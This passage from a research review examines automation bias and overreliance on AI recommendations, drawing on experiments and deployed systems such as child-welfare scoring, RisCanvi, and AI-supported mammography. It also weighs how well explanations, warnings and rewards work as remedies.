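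The 86% measures influence, and none of the choices it counts were errors. Under the checking rule, the loss from taking the "wrong" option was close to zero, so an analyst with no strong preference had little to lose by accepting the agent's. Working with the agent may also have improved the analyses overall. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that 55% of analyses had serious flaws without AI and 6% with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

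The influence matters more when the choices add up. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's preferences on the technical choices alone, which were set by coin flip, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's preference on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 points, which chance could explain (p = 0.069). If the exploratory result holds, a reviewer who scrutinised only the recommendation would miss the agent's earlier influence on it. The researchers also raise the risk that many teams using the same model could make the same arguable choices and mistake the result for independent agreement, a problem that no single analyst would notice.

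When the participants justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This need not be self-deception, because people who find an argument convincing normally give it as their reason without saying where they heard it. Herdagdelen and colleagues accept that the participants may have been persuaded or may have just gone along with the agent, and the trial can't distinguish between these.

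Two features of the design call for some caution. KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The cooperative was also invented, so no participant had years of experience with its farms. Analysts working in their own field would probably have stronger initial preferences.

### Cadets and personnel managers

Armies care about both overreliance and underreliance on advice about targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

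West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm matched its quality more closely. In theory, they could have deferred to it more than the public did, because they expect to fight at a speed that leaves little time for thought, or less, because West Point teaches all its students about military technology and AI.

Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that the cadets' training explains the result. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The public had taken part in an earlier study, when people had less experience of AI. The cadets had not yet commanded anyone, so the result concerns military education more than military experience.

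An automated system may be the source of the discrimination that personnel managers are supposed to prevent. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* with 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested how much money they would pay back. The professionals' pay depended on a chosen applicant's results on the sums when hiring, and on the repayment when lending.

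About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest used a "fair" system that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender affected the score.

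The professionals followed both systems equally often. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. The fair system reduced gender bias but left nationality bias in place, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

Whether this is overreliance depends on what counts as a wrong recommendation. In the researchers' own tests, the generic hiring model predicted performance correctly 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, so a manager who wanted only the best-performing applicant had no reason to resist the discriminatory system. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They seem to have struggled less with noticing the bias than with knowing whether they were supposed to act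 on it.

The results also give little evidence that the professionals selectively followed advice that suited their prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues asked them beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured, and these preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

### What experience changes

Experienced professionals often rely less on a system's recommendations. Among the pathologists, those with longer careers relied on the system less, as did those who were more confident when they worked alone. The system improved estimates on average, so the more experienced pathologists may have lost some accuracy by relying on it less. Rosbach and colleagues also cite work by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of AI suggestions that differed from their own opinion. Such scepticism can protect a correct opinion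 from bad advice, but it looks like confirmation bias when the opinion is wrong.

Doctors can leave good advice unused. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected good answers or not known how to ask for them.

Other evidence suggests that experts do check more. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often split the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, and they got less done. Because the sample was small and participants chose how much to delegate,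 the study describes how experts work more than it measures the effect of expertise.

In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, none of research experience, self-rated expertise or education reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网. Fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. But the result makes sense if expertise mainly helps people recognise mistakes, because the agent's suggestions were all defensible.

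The Transmitter describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a program that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. When the program fails to mark a cancer that a skilled reader would have found alone, the lack of a mark may lead that reader to move on. The group was small, though, and if the researchers picked its members by their unaided scores, regression to the mean would have produced some decline anyway.

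Formal education is not a reliable safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?* includes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes a randomised experiment in which 976 managers worked on business strategy with a purpose-built AI system, with GPT-4o or without AI. Experienced managers produced better work with AI and did not become overconfident, while highly educated managers became more confident without producing better work. The West Point cadets are the exception, but comparing them with the public can't separate the effects of their education there from the traits they arrived with.

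Experience also does not necessarily make people aware of what has influenced them. In another experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, anchored on the prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted that the price had affected them, but the agents mostly denied it and credited the features of the house, the neighbourhood and their own professional judgement.

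## Evidence from systems in use

An experimenter can plant wrong recommendations and count how many people accept, but an organisation using a real system seldom knows which recommendations are wrong. Its records usually contain only what the system proposed and what the person decided. If staff accept 95% of recommendations, that could mean either that they check carefully and the system is right 95% of the time, or that they check very little and the system is right only 80% of the time.

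For many decisions, nobody ever learns the right answer. If a child-protection office decides not to investigate a family, nobody visits the home to find out whether it should have. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, that a system's effect is hard to isolate by comparing decisions before and after its introduction, because other things usually change in the same period.

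### Partial checking

Even where staff can establish the right answer, they usually do so for only some cases. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Staff check the 200 that look odd and correct all 50 errors among them.

| | Recommendations | Actually wrong | Errors in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked because they looked odd | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Not checked | 800 | 50 | 0 |
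| All | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

The log records 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, or 5%, when the true rate is 10%. Counting only the 200 recommendations that staff checked gives 25%, which is too high because staff chose the ones that looked suspicious.

The staff accepted 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but the log contains only the errors they caught, so it also makes overreliance appear to be zero.

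A random audit of the unchecked cases repairs the estimate:

total errors ≈ errors staff found + unchecked cases × (errors in the sample / size of the sample)

If an auditor draws 160 of the 800 unchecked cases at random and establishes the right answer for each, about 10 of the recommendations should be wrong. That rate of 6.25% implies 50 errors among the 800. Adding the 50 that staff found gives 100, or 10% of all recommendations. Because of chance, the estimate from a sample of 160 will usually fall between about 7% and 13%. A sample of 400 narrows that range to about 9% to 11%.

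The sample has to be random, because an auditor who picks odd-looking cases, as the staff do, will miss the same errors. If staff overlook some errors in the cases they check, the auditor needs to sample those cases too. It also helps if the auditor judges each case before seeing the recommendation, which could sway their judgement.

Staff who let 50 errors through are not necessarily biased. With the costs assumed in the theory of checking, a check breaks even when about 6.7% of recommendations are wrong. The error rate among the unchecked cases is 6.25%, so staff would be narrowly right not to check them, though nobody could know this without the audit.

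### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see how staff handle wrong scores on the job. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which allegations to "screen in" (send for investigation). In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records such as a family's earlier contact with the welfare system. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is 18 or more, the call is a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

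The fault wrongly set some inputs to zero, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have given. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017.

The tool influenced which calls the workers screened in. They screened in about 45% of all calls both before and after its introduction, but among calls whose correct score made screening in mandatory, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

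But they followed wrong scores less often. They screened in 66% of all calls shown as mandatory, and 57% of those wrongly shown as mandatory. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They were less successful with scores that were too high, and treated those calls clearly differently from others only in the top range. So they avoided many omission errors but fewer commission errors.

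De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers could often correct for the tool's mistakes. The data are also consistent with workers deciding mostly from the call and the family's records, without noticing the mistakes. A worker's impression from these sources and the correct score both reflect the family's real history, so the decision will match the correct score better than the wrong one. The results rule out blind acceptance, but they don't show how many errors the workers spotted.

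The 57% does not measure overreliance either. The correct score is only a forecast, and most of the miscalculations were small, so many calls wrongly shown as mandatory may still have warranted a visit. Measuring the label's effect would require knowing how many of these calls the workers would have screened in without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not work this out from earlier calls because they could not reproduce the fault in those cases.

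The investigators' findings support the workers' judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. However, this is partial checking again, because nobody investigated the families the workers screened out.

The workers were in a good position to catch errors because the correct records were still in the county's data system, where checking them took little effort, and because they had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. This is consistent with the view that people check when checking is easy, though nobody varied how much effort it took. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

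### Judges who overrule risk scores

Professionals do not always come to depend on a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. The drift could be underreliance, or the judges may have learned that the tool was less useful than they had hoped.

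Overruling a system can also introduce bias. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This resembles the selective adherence in the experiments on teachers, and would fit verification bias if the judges were acting on a stereotype. But judges also know things about a case that the score leaves out, so the override rates alone are not enough to show why they overrode the ratings.

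### RisCanvi and the 95% match

RisCanvi is a risk-assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. Staff interview prisoners and rate them on up to 43 factors, and the software uses the ratings to classify the risk of outcomes such as reoffending as low, medium or high. The result informs decisions on temporary leave and parole. According to an audit by the organisation Eticas, RisCanvi had directly affected the cases of about 7,713 people as of 2022 (reported in Euronews, 2024).

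The best available figure for how often staff override RisCanvi comes from an official's remark. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps of the Catalan justice department says that the algorithm's result matches the decision of the staff who validate it "in 95% of cases, if not more", which puts the override rate at 5% or less. According to Eticas, people mostly seem to accept the algorithm's evaluation by default. Martínez Cristóbal argues that RisCanvi and VioGén, a similar Spanish tool, have led professionals to set aside their own judgement, partly through automation bias and partly because their institutions press them to be cautious.

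The match is weaker evidence of deference than it looks. Staff supply the ratings that the software uses to calculate risk, so the result already reflects much of their own judgement. Most prisoners also fall into the same risk category. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) evaluated RisCanvi on 1,881 releases from 2019, and the error rates it reports imply that RisCanvi predicted reoffending for only about 8% of them. Someone who predicted reoffending for a random 8% of these people would still agree with the algorithm about 85% of the time.

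A high match rate doesn't show that the scores were right, either. Singh and Castillo found that RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who reoffended. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for people who reoffended and people who did not, was 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, found a similar miss rate of 81% for general reoffending with the full 43-factor version. The audit treated only "high" as a prediction of reoffending, so reoffenders rated "medium" counted as missed.

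These figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrong scores the staff let stand. RisCanvi's predictions for the 2019 releases were wrong in 28.5% of cases. If staff changed 5% of the scores, and every change corrected a wrong one, they would still have accepted more than four-fifths of the wrong scores. (The 95% comes from a different period and covers more kinds of risk, so this is only an illustration.)

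That would be a lot of overreliance, but it would not establish automation bias. Staff had to judge people years before anyone could know whether they would reoffend, and much of the error may have been unavoidable. Singh and Castillo's preferred method made about as many mistakes in total, although it missed only 31% of reoffenders. A fair test would compare the staff's decisions with those they would have made without the score. Portela and colleagues came closer in an experiment with a version of RisCanvi. Participants made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. The algorithm made their predictions more accurate, but none of these predictions affected a real prisoner.

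Even when staff justify overriding a score, others may still use the original. Singh and Castillo cite reports of cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors then quoted the original score to oppose parole.

### A hospital chatbot and the doctors' notes

Researchers can also look for deference in doctors' notes, where adopting a program's conclusions may leave traces. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for such traces in a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. About two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot wrote a report with each patient's medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read just before the appointment. For the other patients, the specialist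 received only their age and sex.

Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used the chatbot on their own than for those who did not use it. Tao and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot's reports had changed the doctors' notes. They trained a classifier on part of a sample of 876 notes, and it did little better than chance at identifying which of the remaining notes came from patients who had used the chatbot (P = 0.81). They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's text.

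The trial's design explains some of this result. The researchers let doctors see the report only on the patient's phone, to stop them from copying it into their notes. The result is therefore encouraging for that arrangement, but it is little evidence of what doctors would do with a report they could paste.

Doctors can also adopt a diagnosis without adopting its wording. The researchers compared how many diagnoses, tests and treatments the doctors recorded with and without the chatbot, but not which ones. The doctors reported some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features.

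The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the doctors' in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in under 6%. In the rest, the doctor had left that part of the notes blank, so the diagnoses agreed in more than nine out of ten cases where a comparison was possible. The doctors may have followed the chatbot, or both may have recognised the same common illnesses. The researchers could have separated these explanations by having the chatbot interview the control patients too, hiding its reports from the doctors, and measuring how often the diagnoses still agreed. They also did not track what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, which is necessary to measure overreliance.

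### More cancers found in Swedish screening

The strongest evidence that people can work well with an automated system comes from breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and did not raise more false alarms.

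The researchers also checked for missed cancers by counting those diagnosed between one screening and the next, since a cancer that screening misses may grow until the woman or her doctor notices it. These were 12% less common in the trial's AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial measured the overall effect of working with AI, so its results cannot show how often radiologists gave the AI too much weight. The detection rates correspond to 805 of every 1,000 cancers found with AI and 738 without, a gain of 67. The AI may have helped radiologists find 67 more cancers and caused them to miss none. The totals would be the same if it had helped them find 117 more but led them to miss 50 that it did not flag and that they would have caught alone. Each woman was in only one of the two groups, so nobody can identify the cancers that a different reading would have found.

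The result is therefore compatible with the simulated mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. If a system is wrong rarely enough, its users can defer to it too much and still do better than they did without it. In an earlier report on the Swedish trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A hospital might reasonably accept some automation bias in return for detecting more cancers with less work, but it would still want to know which cancers its radiologists were missing.

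### The strike on a school in Minab

A single disaster can't show how often errors occur, and it is often unclear whether bias played any part. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

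*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

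The three reported causes would be different kinds of failure. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer who compared the target with the same files would have found that everything matched, and would have made a terrible mistake without any bias. Ignored warnings would be closer to a verification bias, but only if the people who approved the target received them and discounted them because they already believed the target was sound. Over-reliance on AI would be automation bias.

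Public reports have not established whether the system proposed the school as a target, what the officers saw, or what they checked. The strikes averaged one every 86 seconds (1,000 in 24 hours), which suggests haste, but one can't work out how long anyone spent on each target without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and how far in advance. Amodei's statement that a human decides does not settle the matter, because automation bias affects the human's decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

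## Trials of explanations, warnings, rewards and easier checking

The simplest remedies leave the recommendation in place and try to get the person to check it. Each could change one term in the rule for a single check, q · r · L > k. An explanation may lower k, the effort of checking. A warning raises the person's estimate of q, the chance that the recommendation is wrong. A reward for accuracy raises L, the reviewer's own loss from a mistake, and training can raise r, the chance of recognising a mistake during a check. All four should therefore act mainly on simplification biases. Someone who checks in order to confirm the recommendation may respond by collecting more support for it, unless the remedy also changes what they look for.

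A fall in overreliance does not prove that people have become better judges, because they may only have become more suspicious. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a reviewer accepts 95% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. If the reviewer corrects every error they catch, they handle 84 cases correctly. A remedy that only makes the reviewer more suspicious might cut acceptance of right recommendations to 88% and of wrong ones to 40%. Overreliance then falls by a third, but the reviewer handles only about 82 cases correctly. A remedy that helps the reviewer recognise mistakes might cut acceptance of wrong recommendations to 40% and leave acceptance of right ones at 95%, so that the reviewer handles 88 cases correctly.

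### What two reviews counted

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) went through 890 papers from 1983 to 2015 and kept 40, six of them from health care. They included a study only if its participants could have checked the automation and done the task by hand. They rated how hard it was to check the automation in each task. Researchers had mostly believed that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically ones that involved diagnosis and were hard to check. They suggested reducing users' mental load.

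The evidence is indirect, because tasks that are hard to check differ from easily checked ones in many other ways. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

A more direct test comes from the experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed medicines with the help of alerts. The first report on it, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), compared simple scenarios, which contained six pieces of information, with complex ones, which contained 17. When the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine, students missed it in 79% of the simple scenarios and 75% of the complex ones. When it raised a false alarm, they followed it in 69% of the simple scenarios and 64% of the complex ones. Complexity therefore did not increase automation bias. But complexity made no difference without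 alerts either, so the longer scenarios may not have been much harder. Checking a false alarm also means reading about only one medicine, however many others are on the list.

The second review is Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. It covers 35 experiments published in journals between January 2015 and April 2025, eleven of them in health care. The experiments had 19,774 participants in total, but 9,000 of them were in a single study of how people identify aircraft. The experimenters most often measured agreement with wrong recommendations (overreliance). Romeo and Conti left out conference papers, in which computer scientists publish much of their work, and acknowledge that their search missed relevant studies. They conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions, and that getting people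 to check recommendations is more promising.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

By the early 2020s, experiments on explanations had produced contradictory results, and two groups of researchers offered similar reasons. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of each strategy against its benefits, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking the answer take much less effort than working it out alone. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argued that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy.

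Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their proposal with mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit from four options, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen also showed the AI's path as a highlighted line, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

The line comes from the system, so just reading it is not checking in the sense used here. But it shows people where to look, and they can compare it with the walls. Suppose a large maze takes 60 seconds to solve and 10 seconds to check by following the line. If one suggestion in five is wrong and checking reveals every mistake, checking without the line is worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake is worth more than five minutes of work. With the line, the threshold falls to 50 seconds. In a maze that anyone can solve at a glance, the line saves almost no time.

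The results from the first 340 participants mostly followed this pattern. The line reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in the small or medium ones. It also raised accuracy there, so people had not just become more suspicious. A second experiment replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), which take more work to follow. These did no better than a suggestion without any explanation. In a third experiment, the part of the path beyond the illegal crossing turned blue, and participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw this version.

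These experiments are good evidence that simplification causes overreliance, because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and errors changed with it. They are weaker evidence that explanations in general reduce overreliance, because the researchers put a visible mistake in every wrong explanation. A language model's justification of a wrong answer may contain no visible mistake, or only one that an expert would notice.

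### Hard to solve and hard to decide

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) seemed to find the reverse in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each subject's profession from five options, such as surgeon, physician or professor. An AI model's prediction appeared above each biography. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the prediction.

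To measure how difficult each biography was, the researchers recorded how often people without AI chose the same profession. If a is the share who gave the most common answer, the difficulty is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

so d is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The researchers called a decision easy if d was below 0.25, which means that more than 80% of people agreed.

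The highlights made people less likely to accept wrong predictions on easy decisions. The benefit shrank as decisions became harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong predictions than people without them.

The two experiments are compatible because their tasks are difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of effort, but it has one clear answer that anyone can confirm, so an explanation can lower k. A biography takes the same effort to read whether or not it is ambiguous. If it could describe either a physician or a surgeon, the obstacle is a low r, which highlights don't raise because knowing which words influenced the model doesn't show which answer is right.

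However, the evidence from the biographies is fairly weak, since it rests on 14 wrongly classified texts. The highlights' effect on agreement with wrong predictions varied significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). When Zhang and colleagues grouped the texts into three levels of difficulty and compared each result with people's unaided answers, they found no significant difference between the two versions at any level. Even on easy decisions, people with highlights accepted more wrong answers than they would have given alone.

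### Reasons that are hard to check

Doctors usually face the second kind of difficulty. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans and asked them to write a diagnosis for each. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

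| Format of the advice | Model's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

(The ranges depend on whether the text that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.)

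Step-by-step reasoning beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The table gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They followed right diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning, which may explain part of the gain.

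Another part comes from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step gave it one more right answer in the 20 cases. Radiologists agreed with about 90% of its right diagnoses and were correct in at most about 70% of the cases where its advice was wrong. At these rates, one extra right answer would add between 1 and 4.5 percentage points to their accuracy. A regression that controlled for whether the advice was right still showed an advantage for the step-by-step format. But the researchers found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

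The list did worst, which is surprising because considering alternatives is a standard remedy for confirmation bias. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. It may also matter who produces the alternatives. A doctor who has to think of a rival diagnosis must search for evidence that fits it, whereas the rivals in a ranked list have already been judged. The comparison is uneven, though, because the model's first choice was wrong more often in this format, and the additional errors may have been harder to spot.

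Images can have a similar effect. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps showing the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

A field experiment on judging new ideas gives another reason for caution. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 innovations, making 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw only an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156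 community screeners working with MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures.

Lane and colleagues found that the rationales made evaluators rely more on the AI when under a high mental load. They also report signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. In a conference version of the study, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) add that the rationales swayed subjective assessments at every level of expertise.

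This fits Fok and Weld's argument. Evaluators cannot check a claim that an idea is "unlikely to scale" the way they can trace a line through a maze, so the rationale gives them a reason to agree without making the recommendation easier to check. The role of mental load suggests simplification. But a persuasive rationale could also make the remaining evidence seem to fit, as Simon and Read's network account implies, and the experiment did not vary what evaluators looked for. Greater reliance is also overreliance only when the recommendations are wrong, which is hard to establish for an early-stage innovation.

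### Warnings, responsibility and summary scores

Organisations can add warnings to any system at almost no cost. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two kinds of warning in an experiment on hiring. Their 93 participants, nearly all of them students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers planted three errors in each set of applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title.

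One group received only basic instructions. A second also read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. A third read that European data-protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. Half of each group saw a single percentage score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. This made six conditions, with about 15 people in each.

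The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, people who had read it opened 15 pages of detail on average, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. But the warned group did not choose better applicants. They picked an average of 4.4 of the five suitable applicants in both tasks, while the group with basic instructions picked 4.1 in the first and 4.5 in the second.

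This may be because the task was easy, which left little room for improvement. It may also be because some of the extra effort went to the chatbot conversations, while the planted errors were visible only in the applicants' professional details. The increase in checking is itself uncertain. Kupfer and colleagues compared the warned group with the group given basic instructions on time, clicks and pages at three levels of the dashboard in two tasks, and only four of these 18 comparisons showed a significant difference.

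Warned participants nevertheless rated their decisions more highly, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. Two of the four questions behind this rating were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the assessments unchecked, so the rating partly measures effort. Still, if a manager asked staff whether the warning had worked, their answers would probably be too favourable.

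A warning tells people that mistakes exist but not where to find them. It should therefore help those who skip checks because they believe the system never fails, and do little for those who look and don't recognise the mistake. In the prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues told all the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. The students still obeyed the false alarm in 64% of the scenarios that contained one. (Without an unwarned group, nobody can say whether the figure would otherwise have been higher.)

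The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants than the group with basic instructions. Earlier evidence was more favourable. The abstract of a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, which Ethical Psychology (2026) reproduces, lists emphasis on users' accountability among the factors that reduce automation bias. In a flight simulation from 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people checked more and made better decisions when held responsible for their overall performance or accuracy.

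The wording may explain the difference. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which performance improved when people were held responsible for how they decided, but not when they were held responsible for the outcome. Laboratory participants also expect the experimenter to judge them, so the group with basic instructions may already have felt accountable. Under the rule, responsibility works only if it increases the loss that the reviewer personally feels, and a sentence about data-protection law may not do that if reviewers face no consequences for mistakes.

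In the first task, people who saw a single score spent 106 seconds on the overview page, compared with 181 for those who saw three ratings. The two groups did not differ in the time they spent on the deeper pages, where the errors were visible, or in the quality of their choices. Romeo and Conti take the shorter time on the overview page as a sign that highly aggregated data reduce checking, but one number takes less time to read than three. Kupfer and colleagues rejected their own hypothesis that the single score would reduce checking, though they still advise against such scores.

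### Why rewards help in some experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested rewards in a fourth experiment, in which 114 people solved large mazes for $0.01 each in one half of the session and $0.50 each in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. If one suggestion in five is wrong, a check that always reveals the mistake is worth, on average, 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher.

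Other experiments with rewards had mixed results:

| Task | Reward | How people could find a mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | $0.50 instead of $0.01 per maze | Follow the path or solve the maze | Overreliance fell |
| Reasoning puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | $0.20 and a lottery ticket per right answer, with feedback | Work through the puzzle | People overrode 42% of wrong answers instead of 20% |
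| Film details (Marcoccia and colleagues) | $0.10 won or lost per answer | Remember the film | Right answers rose from 11% to 16% |
| Emissions tables (Beck and colleagues) | £0.75 for the top tenth of participants | Apply rules that many did not understand | No meaningful change |
| Specialist questions (Recchia and colleagues) | $15 per right answer | Research an unfamiliar field | Confidence in wrong answers still rose |

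The size of the reward does not explain these results, since the largest reward had little visible effect. The rewards worked best where an ordinary person could find the mistake by trying harder. If r is close to zero, q · r · L stays close to zero however large L becomes. The chance of receiving the money also matters. Checking one table slightly more carefully would hardly have improved a participant's chance of winning Beck and colleagues' bonus.

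Shaw and Nave combined the reward with feedback in their puzzles, and the mazes help to separate the two effects. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only during practice, and the higher reward still reduced overreliance in the test. Money alone can therefore be enough, at least when the mistake is easy to find. The evidence for feedback alone is weaker. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti review, 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with automated advice, and feedback intended to adjust their trust did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. Feedback may still help someone who has badly misjudged how often a system fails.

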